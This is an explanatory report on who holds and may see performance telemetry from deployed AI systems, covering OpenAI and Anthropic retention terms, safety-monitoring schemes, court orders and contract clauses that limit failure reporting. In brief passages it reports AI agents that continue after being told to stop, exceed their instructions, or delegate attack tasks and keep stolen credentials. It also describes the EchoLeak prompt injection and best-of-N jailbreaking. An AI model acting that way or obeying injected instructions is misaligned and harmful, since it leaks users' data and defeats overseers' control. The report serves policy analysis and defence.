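# Who Gets Access to Performance Data from Deployed AI Systems Under Commercial Contracts

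## What performance telemetry is and who holds it

Performance telemetry is the record of what an AI system did in use and how well it did it. It includes logs of questions and answers, timings, error reports, users' complaints, and the files that companies open when something goes wrong. Companies collected such records from ordinary software long before modern AI, but the records matter more for AI systems because testing before release catches less. The same input can produce different outputs, and real users make requests that no tester thought to try. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists false claims, security exploits and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the problems of systems already in use.

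Private companies hold most performance telemetry. Which company holds which part depends on where the model runs and on the contracts in the supply chain. A statute or court order can override those contracts, but only for particular kinds of records or events.

Several parties may handle a single request. The developer trains the model. A cloud host runs the model on its own computers and often sells access to it under its own contract. An integrator builds a product around the model, such as a tool that drafts replies for insurance staff. The deployer is the organisation that uses the product in its own work or offers it to its customers, and the end user is the person who uses it directly. The vendor is whoever sells the product to the deployer, and can be the developer, the cloud host or the integrator. Regulators and researchers are outside this chain and depend on someone inside it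 for records. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no single actor can see every sign of harm, because the signs are spread across cloud providers, partner companies and the applications built on a model.

### The layers of telemetry

The most complete layer of telemetry is the content log, which records what someone sent to a model and the model's output. A reader can use it to find invented facts, leaked personal data, bad advice and refusals of harmless requests, if the error is recognisable from the text alone. If the system reads web pages or emails, the log has to include those as well. Otherwise an investigator may miss a prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model will read.

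Metadata is data about a request other than its content, such as the time, the length, the model version, how long the answer took, or the verdict of a classifier (a program that labels text, for instance as possible abuse). Engineers can use it to detect outages, slowdowns and sudden jumps in blocked requests, and can use the version number to match a rise in failures to an update. They usually can't detect a fluent wrong answer from metadata, because it takes about as long and costs about as much as a right one.

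AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, need a further layer of telemetry, the action trace. Anthropic offers a tracing feature for its coding agent, Claude Code, that links each prompt to the model requests and tool actions it triggers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies which records help expose each cause of failure. The developer's standing instructions and the logs of the code around the model point to faults in the system itself. User prompts, outside documents and tool errors point to faults in the context, such as an unclear task or a broken tool. To find an error in how the agent handled the task, an investigator needs its actions and its reasoning trace, the working that the model writes out before it acts. This reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer.

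Outsiders without these records can only partly diagnose a failure. In EchoLeak, for example, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot meant that a malicious email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories described what had happened. From these advisories, Ezell and colleagues could establish that Copilot's filters had failed. They could not establish whether the model had confused the hidden commands with the user's own or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway, which matters because the two faults need different repairs.

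User feedback includes ratings, complaints and support tickets, and it reveals failures that automated monitors have no rule to detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which 38.3% of incidents were reported by people rather than automated monitors. But feedback is also sparse and unrepresentative. A participant in one of NIST's workshops expected that users would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer them.

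Performance data also includes records of real-world outcomes, such as whether the patient had the disease, whether the insurance claim was valid, or whether the code worked once customers relied on it. The deployer keeps these records in its business files, and for many failures they are the only proof that an answer was wrong. Rao and colleagues quote a description of such after-the-fact labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

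An incident file combines data from the other layers about one event with the version in use, recent changes and the likely cause. It is most useful for failures that have several causes or keep coming back. Near misses, failures that could have caused serious harm but did not, rarely get their own file. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

### Who can see what on three routes

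A deployer can reach a model through the developer's interface, through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, or by running an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on its own machines. The table shows who can technically see each layer. In the table, "zero data retention" refers to a contract option under which the vendor does not store prompts or answers after processing them. An integrator can also see whatever passes through its own servers, whichever route the deployer uses.

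| Layer | Developer's own interface | Cloud company's platform | Deployer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content logs | Developer, unless zero data retention applies; deployer, if it keeps a copy | Cloud host, unless zero data retention applies; deployer, if it keeps a copy; developer, only if requests go on to its servers | Deployer |
| Metadata | Developer, across all customers; deployer, for its own requests | Cloud host, across all customers; deployer, for its own requests; developer, only what its apps report back | Deployer |
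| Agent action traces | Deployer, if it turns tracing on; developer, the part that passes through the model | Deployer, if it turns tracing on; cloud host, the part that passes through the model | Deployer |
| User feedback | Developer, from its own apps; deployer, from products it runs | Deployer; developer, only if its app has a working feedback channel | Deployer |
| Real-world outcomes | Deployer and the people affected | Deployer and the people affected | Deployer and the people affected |
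| Incident files | Developer and deployer, each its own | Cloud host, developer and deployer, each its own | Deployer |

No route gives a regulator or a researcher direct access to anything.

Default settings largely determine who receives performance telemetry. According to *Data usage*, a page in Anthropic's product documentation, a copy of Claude Code that connects directly to Anthropic sends the company operational metrics such as response times, and sends error logs to Sentry, an outside error-tracking service. Users can also submit a whole conversation, including code, with the /feedback command. For customers who connect through Bedrock, Vertex or Foundry, all three are off by default, though a host platform can apply a setting that turns metrics back on. A short satisfaction survey runs however the customer connects, but it records only the rating unless the user separately agrees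 to share the transcript.

Anthropic chose differently for its desktop application. Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress* explains that on a cloud route, conversation content goes only to the endpoint the customer configured, while crash reports and usage analytics go to Anthropic unless the customer turns them off. If a customer disables crash reports, Anthropic has "zero remote visibility into failures" on the customer's machines, and the customer must collect logs and send them by hand to get help. Two products from one developer, on the same cloud platform, can therefore give that developer quite different information about failures.

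Content sent to a model through a cloud company does not necessarily stay with that company. Requests to Claude through Microsoft Foundry can go on to Anthropic's infrastructure, depending on the hosting option. The cloud company may also read the content itself. Microsoft's abuse monitoring for OpenAI's models on Azure includes human review. Eligible customers can apply to modify the monitoring, but Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

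Deployers often collect less data than is available to them. Anthropic lets customers of its desktop application export session records to their own collector, and by default the export contains event names, durations and errors but no message text. Customers can add prompts, answers and tool outputs, which the export does not send to Anthropic. Tracing in Claude Code is also off by default. OpenAI offers ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers a compliance service for pulling logs and metadata from their own workspace. Only end users have the details of the accounts they opened to an agent, their browser settings and the software on their computers.

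A deployer that runs a model on its own machines can record everything, and nobody else has any of the data unless the deployer shares it. This arrangement is the most private, but it is the worst for spotting a fault that affects many users. A NIST workshop participant described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

### Holding, reading, using and disclosing

The rights to hold a telemetry log, read it, use it for a particular purpose and disclose it to others can belong to different parties. Contracts often treat a customer's data as one thing that somebody owns. OpenAI, for example, tells its business customers, "You own and control your data", but ownership alone does not establish who has each of these rights over telemetry.

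OpenAI treats the rights to hold, read and train on customer data separately in the options for its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to its models. By default, the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers. It may not train models on customers' data unless they agree. Under zero data retention, it does not hold the content, with narrow exceptions such as images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Under Private Retention, it holds the content in encrypted form, but its staff may not read it unless the law requires them to. Under Safety Retention, staff may read only content that classifiers have flagged.

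A company can even use data that it neither holds nor reads. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, arguing that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. The content can stay on infrastructure the customer controls, while automated systems return a limited safety signal, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*. By contrast, Anthropic had at first required business customers to accept retention for its most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

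All of these measures exist to catch misuse. A vendor with the right to search a log for misuse does not necessarily have the right, or the staff, to search it for wrong answers.

Outsiders' access to telemetry depends on whether its holder has the right to disclose it. A deployer may be able to read all its logs but have promised not to publish them, and a developer may have made the same promise to its customers. Rao and colleagues record this obstacle and also note that activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can lawfully share without consent.

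Data reaches someone outside the chain in four ways. A contract can grant access, as when a buyer negotiates for error reports. A statute can require disclosure, as the EU's AI Act does by obliging companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. A court can order a company to preserve records or hand them over, and OpenAI's API terms allow longer retention where the law requires it. Or a company can publish data voluntarily. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that Anthropic and OpenAI have released anonymised usage statistics, but judge disclosure limited overall. Anthropic has a system for such work, Clio, which sorts chat transcripts into clusters and labels them. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), its purpose is to find patterns of use that nobody knew to look for.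 Such statistics show what people ask for, but provide much less information about how often the answers fail.

### An invented example: fifty deployers and one update

In this hypothetical example, fifty insurers use the same model to answer questions about claims. Each sends 40,000 requests a month, and 1 answer in 20,000 is badly wrong, so each insurer sees an average of 2 failures a month, and all fifty together see 100. The developer then releases an update that raises the failure rate by half.

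Each insurer now sees about 3 failures a month, up from the usual 2. If failures are rare and independent, the monthly count typically varies by roughly the square root of the expected number, which is its standard deviation. For one insurer that is √2, or about 1.4, so the increase is only 0.7 standard deviations. Even without the update, an insurer would see 3 or more failures in about one month out of three, so seeing 3 gives it no grounds for a complaint.

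For the fifty insurers together, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is √100 = 10. The new total of 150 is (150 − 100) / 10 = 5 standard deviations above that, and chance alone would produce such a month about twice in a million. A single insurer would need to count for 50 months to gather equally strong evidence.

The vendor may hold all 2 million requests and still miss the change in performance. Its logs contain 150 bad answers among 1,999,850 acceptable ones, and the bad answers are as fluent and fast as the rest and trigger no error code. The proof that an answer was wrong is in an insurer's claims file, which records an employee's finding that the policy did not cover the damage after all. Someone has to match the requests with these findings to detect the change.

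Incomplete reporting weakens the signal. If the insurers pass on half of the failures they find, the pooled count rises from 50 to 75, a rise of about 3.5 standard deviations. If they pass on a tenth, it rises from 10 to 15, and chance alone would produce a count that high about one month in twelve. A count of complaints can also rise because people are more willing to complain than before.

Anthropic had this problem in the spring of 2026, when users complained that Claude Code had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes the company had made between March 4 and April 16. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning in sessions resumed after an hour's pause, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule,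 so the combined effect looked like a vague and uneven decline. Staff found the early reports hard to tell from normal variation, and at first they could not reproduce the faults in their own use of the product or in tests. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and staff took more than a week to find its cause.

Unlike in the invented case, the faults lay in the product around the model, where the developer's own telemetry should be at its best. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic said that people who used the /feedback command or posted reproducible examples online ultimately allowed it to identify and fix the problems. Anthropic now documents that command as off by default for customers who reach Claude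 Code through Bedrock, Vertex or Foundry.

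## What AI companies' standard terms let them keep and see

Suppose one of the fifty insurers in the invented example sends a single request to an OpenAI model through the API. The insurer includes a policyholder's letter about water damage and the text of the policy, and asks whether the policy covers the claim. The model incorrectly answers yes. The insurer accepted OpenAI's standard terms online and hasn't changed any default settings.

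### What OpenAI keeps by default

OpenAI may store this exchange in two places. According to its API documentation, it may keep the exchange in an abuse-monitoring log for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires that or if it needs the data to protect its services or other people from harm. It may also keep "application state", the data that a feature needs in order to work, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. How long it keeps application state depends on the endpoint, the address in the API to which the insurer's software sends a given kind of task, so two insurers with identical contracts can leave very different records if their programmers choose different endpoints. Through the Responses endpoint, OpenAI stores the exchange for at least 30 days unless the insurer turns storage off. Through the Conversations endpoint, it stores the exchange until the insurer deletes it.

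A 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement lets the company use these copies, like other customer content, only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. OpenAI may not use the content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. This protects the insurer's secrets, but it also rules out the most obvious use of the log for quality control. On a plain reading, OpenAI's staff could not search the insurer's traffic for wrong coverage decisions in order to fix the next model. The agreement leaves that search to the insurer, which is "solely responsible" for "evaluating the accuracy and appropriateness of Output". OpenAI's staff could apparently still look into the wrong answer if the insurer asked for help, because support is part of the service.

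Feedback falls under the opposite rule. If the insurer reports the mistake, OpenAI gains the right to "use and exploit Feedback without restriction or compensation". A developer therefore relies heavily on its business customers choosing to report failures, as Anthropic did when it looked for the faults in Claude Code.

OpenAI's staff may read the default logs, since the company exempts them from human review only under special arrangements. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), effective January 1, 2026, sets further conditions for personal data such as the policyholder's letter. Everyone OpenAI authorises to process the data must have a duty of confidentiality. OpenAI may pass data to subcontractors on a published list, and a customer has 30 days to object to a new subcontractor. If the police make a binding demand for the data, OpenAI will tell the customer where the law permits.

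The insurer may audit or inspect OpenAI only where data-protection law requires it, and then only once a year, at the insurer's expense, to confirm that OpenAI handles personal data as promised. Such an audit would not show how often the model misreads insurance policies, and the insurer could not publish the results even if it did, because they are OpenAI's confidential information. Other clauses, on benchmarking and disclosure, may limit what the insurer can say about its own findings.

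When the contract ends, OpenAI deletes customer content within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the content or the customer has agreed otherwise. The customer can ask for personal data to be returned instead. The agreement lets OpenAI keep abusive content and, if it has suspended or terminated the customer's access, share information about that content with others "as reasonably necessary to protect the Services or any third party". No similar clause lets OpenAI warn other insurers about a pattern of wrong answers in one customer's files.

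The insurer can retrieve a stored response while OpenAI still has it, much as ChatGPT Enterprise customers can pull logs through the compliance service. But an employee may discover the error months later, when the claim reaches a loss adjuster. By then the 30 days have passed, and the insurer has a record of the exchange only if it kept its own log.

### Opting out of the log

Customers who don't want OpenAI to hold this material can apply for either of two options. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps customer content out of the abuse-monitoring log but leaves all the platform's features available. Zero Data Retention also keeps customer content out of the log, and it blocks the storage setting on the main endpoints so that a programmer cannot turn storage on by accident. Both need OpenAI's prior approval and retain the exception for suspected child sexual abuse material. A customer that uses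 either option becomes responsible for making sure that its users follow OpenAI's policies.

Zero Data Retention does not cover every product. Even with the option switched on, OpenAI stores the material if the insurer uploads its policy documents as files, sends a batch of claims for overnight processing or fine-tunes a model. It also stores data from its hosted evaluation tool, which customers use to measure how well a model does on their own test cases. OpenAI logs this evaluation data for 30 days and keeps the stored part until the customer deletes it. An insurer with a strict no-storage policy would have to build its own tests elsewhere.

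The option also removes less than its name suggests. OpenAI excludes content from the log, but separately defines "system data", which includes metadata and usage statistics without customer content. Its promise to store a customer's content in a chosen region does not cover system data. OpenAI may also hold an encrypted form of the model's intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests. If the model calls an outside tool, the tool's operator follows its own retention policy.

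Customers outside the United States often have to opt out of the default log to have their data stored locally. OpenAI offers storage in Europe, Japan, Canada and other regions only to customers it has approved for abuse-monitoring controls. Demand for local storage therefore tends to reduce how much the developer records about what its models did in those countries.

Anthropic has offered a similar arrangement, also subject to approval. Under it, Anthropic stores no inputs or outputs except where it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse, but it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the arrangement covers the API and products that use the customer's API key, but not beta products or Anthropic's chat product for companies.

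Before 2026, a business could expect the same promises from Anthropic for every model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, treated prompts and answers as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic could not train models on content from paid services and had to destroy confidential information promptly on request, except for copies in automated backups. The current terms include a programme for customers to volunteer their data for training, and special rules for the most capable models.

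### What the developer sees through a cloud company

An insurer that already keeps its records with Amazon or Google may prefer to use Claude through that company's cloud, which for most Claude models keeps prompts away from Anthropic. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the technology behind Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI "does not give Anthropic access to any Customer instance", including the inputs and outputs. Amazon's Bedrock documentation described the same separation in 2025. Amazon ran copies of the models in accounts that model developers could not enter, and those developers could not read Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts. Microsoft's documentation of that year likewise stated that OpenAI had no access to the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI models on Azure. The cloud company may monitor for abuse in the developer's place.

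It is hard to tell from a product's name who receives the data. Amazon customers can use Claude through Bedrock, where Amazon hosts the model, or through a separate service called Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles retained data itself under the same controls as for direct customers. Anthropic's terms do not list Microsoft Foundry among the platforms hosted by the cloud company, which is consistent with some Claude requests made through Foundry going to Anthropic's servers.

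The clause about Bedrock and Vertex is "Subject to Section F.2", which reserves a right that Anthropic's terms otherwise disclaim. The section concerns Anthropic's most capable models, which the company calls Covered Models. Even when customers use these models through a cloud platform, Anthropic processes prompts, outputs and other usage data on their behalf, and customers must confirm this to the cloud company. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds that the retained data stays in Amazon's or Google's environment, which limits where copies can go but does not determine who may examine them.

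### Why zero retention conflicts with safety monitoring

Under zero retention, a vendor can check a request only as it arrives. Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that this is no longer enough. One of Anthropic's examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If a filter has a 99.5% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 400 variations has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰) of getting at least one through.

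That case alone would not justify keeping anyone's prompts, because about 398 blocked requests from one account would stand out in the classifier results, which Anthropic kept even under zero retention. Content matters more when each step looks harmless and the filter blocks nothing. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. OpenAI cites bad actors who coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research, and agents that continue after being told to stop.

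Letting an AI company keep and see its data is a considerable burden for a bank or a hospital. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that firms must notify their own customers and update contracts when they add a vendor that stores their data. Some also handle privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, which only authorised people may read. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models after Anthropic began to require data retention.

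### Anthropic's Covered Models

Anthropic at first put monitoring ahead of customers' zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Its terms allow it to designate a model as a Covered Model and to "retain and perform safety reviews on Inputs, Outputs, and other data" about the customer's use of that model. The clause "supersedes any modified retention commitments (e.g., ZDR)", so customers that had negotiated zero retention lost it for these models. US government buyers may have a separate contract clause that overrides commercial terms like these.

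The policy took effect on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic designated Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, which is generally available. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as added on August 31, and Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Older Claude models remain available with zero retention, but not in the same workspace as the designated models. An insurer that wants Fable for its fraud team and zero retention for its medical claims therefore needs separate workspaces, and on Microsoft's platform it needs a second Azure subscription.

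By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. Anthropic permits human review through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged something as potentially harmful. A small group of approved reviewers reads the conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each time they open one. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive records of access. Anthropic describes these substantial limits in its help pages, but the contract clause contains neither the 30-day period nor the restriction to approved reviewers. A customer that relies on either would be safer having it written into its own agreement.

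In return, the vendor can check a month of traffic for misuse. A classifier for cyberattacks or biological weapons work would not flag the insurer's error about water damage.

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which moves the stored data into cloud storage that the customer controls. It also offered eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models until the new system was ready. More than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, helped design the system. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The system is in public beta, so the Covered Models terms remain the default for everyone else.

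Anthropic's automated safeguards scan a rolling window of stored exchanges for signs of serious misuse, such as leaked credentials or attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities. When they find a pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can collect from its storage or through an API and load into its usual security software. According to Pogorelec, a case contains no prompts or responses, neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations, and no one uses them to train models or classifiers. On Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud company runs the safeguards itself, and the data never leaves its environment. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come.

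The customer pays for the storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now also has to staff the alert queue. The arrangement gives the insurer's security team a new feed of warnings about its own agents, including agents that exceed their instructions. An agent exceeding its instructions is a system failure as well as a security event, and the customer may learn of it first. Anthropic's announcement does not specify how much of each warning Anthropic receives.

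### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic's reversal, and has published more than Anthropic about what the vendor learns. OpenAI receives a safety signal containing only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can act on the signal, for instance by restricting the account, and a customer that wants to contest the decision can choose to send OpenAI the relevant exchanges.

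*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, draws on OpenAI's implementation guide and reports that OpenAI began a phased rollout of the storage system on September 22, 2026. The system saves an exchange only if a safety classifier refers it or it falls into a sample. It encrypts the prompt and the answer and writes them to the customer's own storage with a 30-day expiry. The customer may not set its storage to delete them earlier. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is, but when the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI cannot open the record with its key alone.

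Convective also points out that the word "personnel" in OpenAI's promise covers only people, and automated systems still process the content. A customer has to trust that those systems return only the category and severity. Encryption protects the stored copy, but a classifier cannot read encrypted text, so the protection depends on how OpenAI has built the system that decrypts and examines the text.

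OpenAI may, after written notice, declare particular models ineligible for either of a customer's opt-outs. It then moves the customer to Private Retention, which keeps encrypted logs, or to Safety Retention, which includes human review of flagged content. OpenAI reserves Safety Retention for cases in which it is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". Anthropic's override applies by default to every customer that uses a covered model, while OpenAI's applies to individual customers. This makes OpenAI's override less intrusive for most customers but harder for any one of them to predict.

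The table compares the main arrangements. It leaves out legal demands and the exception for suspected child abuse images.

| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who else may read it | What the customer takes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI, usually up to 30 days | Authorised OpenAI staff and subcontractors | No extra work |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer's cloud storage, 30 days, for flagged and sampled exchanges | Nobody, unless the customer shares it | Storage and alerts |
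| Anthropic, Covered Models by default | Anthropic, or the cloud host on Bedrock and Google's platform, at least 30 days | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag | Separate workspaces for zero-retention work |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's cloud storage | Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud host | Storage bills and staff to review alerts |

Neither new system gives regulators or researchers access to these records. Both also reduce what the developer can learn about ordinary errors, because the developer no longer keeps the text and so can't search it even if the customer consents. If the insurer later agrees to help OpenAI study wrong coverage decisions, the insurer will have to supply the examples from its own records.

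These options are for businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention. Court orders also affected consumer chats more than other records.

### When a court overrides the terms

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Part of the dispute was whether people had used ChatGPT to get the text of news articles, and the news organisations suing OpenAI feared that it was deleting evidence when it deleted users' chats. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, of the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion.

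The order suspended the 30-day limit for customers on default terms. OpenAI told users that the order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without a zero-retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers and API customers with zero retention were exempt. The zero-retention customers were exempt as much because OpenAI had stored no content to preserve as because of their contract. An insurer on the default API terms would have had its policyholders' letters in OpenAI's legal archive, even though the insurer had no part in the lawsuit.

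OpenAI had not broken its contracts, because they allow storage that the law requires. The company objected to the order on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it. The duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside.

People outside OpenAI gained access to chats through a separate order, not through the preservation requirement. On November 7, 2025, Judge Wang told OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI had drawn the sample from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. It wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. Judge Wang refused to reconsider in December, finding that the court's confidentiality order and the removal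 of identifying details protected users well enough. Judge Stein affirmed her decision on January 5, 2026. OpenAI said the production did not affect Enterprise, Edu, Business or API customers.

The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts gained access to a large random sample of users' conversations with a deployed AI system, which OpenAI had not made public. They could examine the sample for the lawsuit, under the court's confidentiality order. If they came across bad medical advice or invented facts while searching for copied articles, the order gave them no right to publish those conversations.

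With customer-held storage, a court could still order OpenAI to produce the alerts and the index that it keeps under Private Safety Processing, but a party that wanted the conversations would probably have to demand them from the insurer, which stores them and holds the keys needed to open them.

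## Contract clauses that stop customers from reporting failures

Suppose the insurer's own log shows that the model misread the water-damage policy, and the insurer wants to warn the other forty-nine insurers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms generally allow this once the policyholder's details are removed, because the insurer is reporting what it observed itself. It has less freedom if the product is a preview, if the vendor shared the information in confidence, or if it privately negotiated a stricter contract. Older software contracts were much more restrictive. For years, clauses in some American hospitals' contracts could stop doctors from showing a faulty screen to colleagues elsewhere.

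### Confidentiality

OpenAI's 2025 agreement defines confidential information as business, technical or financial material "disclosed by Discloser to Recipient" that is labeled confidential or that the recipient should reasonably understand to be confidential. Prompts and answers count as the customer's confidential information, so the clause restricts OpenAI's use of the wrong answer but leaves the insurer free to publish it. A failure rate that the insurer calculates from its own claims files falls outside the definition because OpenAI didn't disclose it. The agreement also exempts anything the recipient "independently developed" without using the other party's confidential information.

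The clause matters more once the customer asks for help. If an OpenAI engineer emails the insurer to explain which change caused the errors, the insurer should probably treat the email as confidential. The insurer could then tell other insurers that the model fails but not why, and they might need to know why to choose a fix.

If a customer breaches the confidentiality clause, OpenAI could seek a court order to stop the disclosure. It could also claim lost profits, which the agreement normally rules out. The agreement caps damages at twelve months' fees except for wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that a deliberate leak falls under that exception. A cautious legal department may therefore refuse to publish even material that the clause doesn't cover.

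Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, its contract for American schools, has a similar definition and similar exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic both let a customer disclose what the law requires. OpenAI asks the customer to make reasonable efforts to give notice first, while Anthropic also expects the customer to "fully cooperate" with its efforts to prevent or narrow the disclosure. Neither exception covers a customer that volunteers a vendor's secrets to a regulator, however serious the danger. Google (2019), in terms for US government customers, waived advance notice where a legal demand concerns a danger of death or serious injury, but the waiver does not cover voluntary disclosure. Google's 2025 public-sector agreement includes a further exception for public bodies that may have to comply with freedom-of-information law.

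Contracts for preview products restrict disclosure much more broadly. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), claims ownership of customers' "observations or information regarding the performance" of its beta services. Customers may use those observations only for their own internal evaluation, and AWS treats both the observations and the beta's existence as its confidential information. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers to "disclose Generated Output to a third party" without written permission. Read literally, that would stop the insurer from showing a wrong answer to a university researcher. Google exempts a long list of preview models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, when customers use them through its main AI platform.

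### Bans on publishing benchmarks

In 1983 David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published speed benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing products, of several database programs. Oracle's program did badly. As the story is usually told, Oracle responded by forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its consent. Other database companies copied the restriction, which became known as the DeWitt clause.

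An ordinary DeWitt clause lets a customer run a test but not share the results. Microsoft (2021) went further in its API terms, which told developers not to use the interfaces "to conduct performance testing of a Microsoft Offering unless expressly permitted".

OpenAI's 2025 agreement, Anthropic's school terms and Anthropic's 2024 commercial terms do not restrict benchmarks. AWS and Google Cloud allow customers to test their services and publish the results, on two conditions. The customer must disclose everything needed to replicate the test, and must let the cloud company test the customer's products and publish those results. *DeWitt Clause*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, quotes a version of Google's term that also required prior written consent. As of July 2026, Google requires consent only when the customer is testing on behalf of a large rival cloud provider.

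AWS's right to test the customer's products in return would matter little to an insurer. It matters more to technology companies, because AWS claims it "irrespective of any restrictions on Benchmarks" in their terms. A blog post carried by Hacklines suggests that AWS could use this right to respond to competitors whose licences ban benchmarks.

The replication condition is harder to meet with AI than with databases. Anyone can rerun a database speed test on made-up records, but the insurer's best evidence is a set of real letters from policyholders, which it can't publish. It could write artificial cases instead, but they would be weaker evidence of how the model fails in actual use. It is also unclear when the condition applies. A single mistake an employee notices at work is hardly a benchmark, but AWS's definition includes "comparative tests or evaluations", which might cover a failure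 rate the insurer calculates from its logs.

Google adds a restriction that AWS does not. Its customers may run tests themselves but "may not permit a third party to" do so. An insurer without statisticians apparently couldn't ask a university to run the tests for it. The university could open its own account and test the model, but it wouldn't have the insurer's cases.

### Reverse engineering and competing products

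Vendors ban reverse engineering mainly to stop customers from copying their models. OpenAI's ban covers "model extraction or stealing attacks" and other attempts to discover a service's underlying components, except where the law overrides it. Microsoft's 2025 customer agreement has a similar exception. Anthropic's customers may not "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" or help anyone else try. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, found the same wording in Anthropic's main commercial contract in May 2026.

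An insurer that records a wrong answer is not reverse engineering the model, but it comes closer if it tries to explain the answer, for instance by getting the model to reveal its hidden instructions. OpenAI also forbids customers to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations", and Microsoft's 2024 policy for its online services forbids them to evade restrictions in "Metaprompts", the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. These terms are a problem for anyone who wants to report that a safeguard doesn't work, because they generally have to defeat it to find out. Some companies promise not to pursue researchers who do this in good faith.

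Other terms limit how much evidence a customer can collect. Under OpenAI's terms for teachers, updated in January 2026, users may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". A teacher can copy bad answers by hand but can't use a program to collect them in bulk, as business customers can through the API.

Bans on competing use rarely affect a plain failure report, but they may affect the tools that customers build to find failures. OpenAI's business agreement bars customers from using its models' answers to develop competing AI models, except for models that mainly classify data and that the customer doesn't distribute. The insurer could therefore train a classifier on its old logs to flag likely coverage errors, and use it in-house. If it gave the classifier to the other forty-nine insurers, it would lose the exception and would have to argue that the classifier doesn't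 compete with anything OpenAI sells. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers, in a copy from May 2026, contains the same restrictions.

### Non-disparagement and publicity

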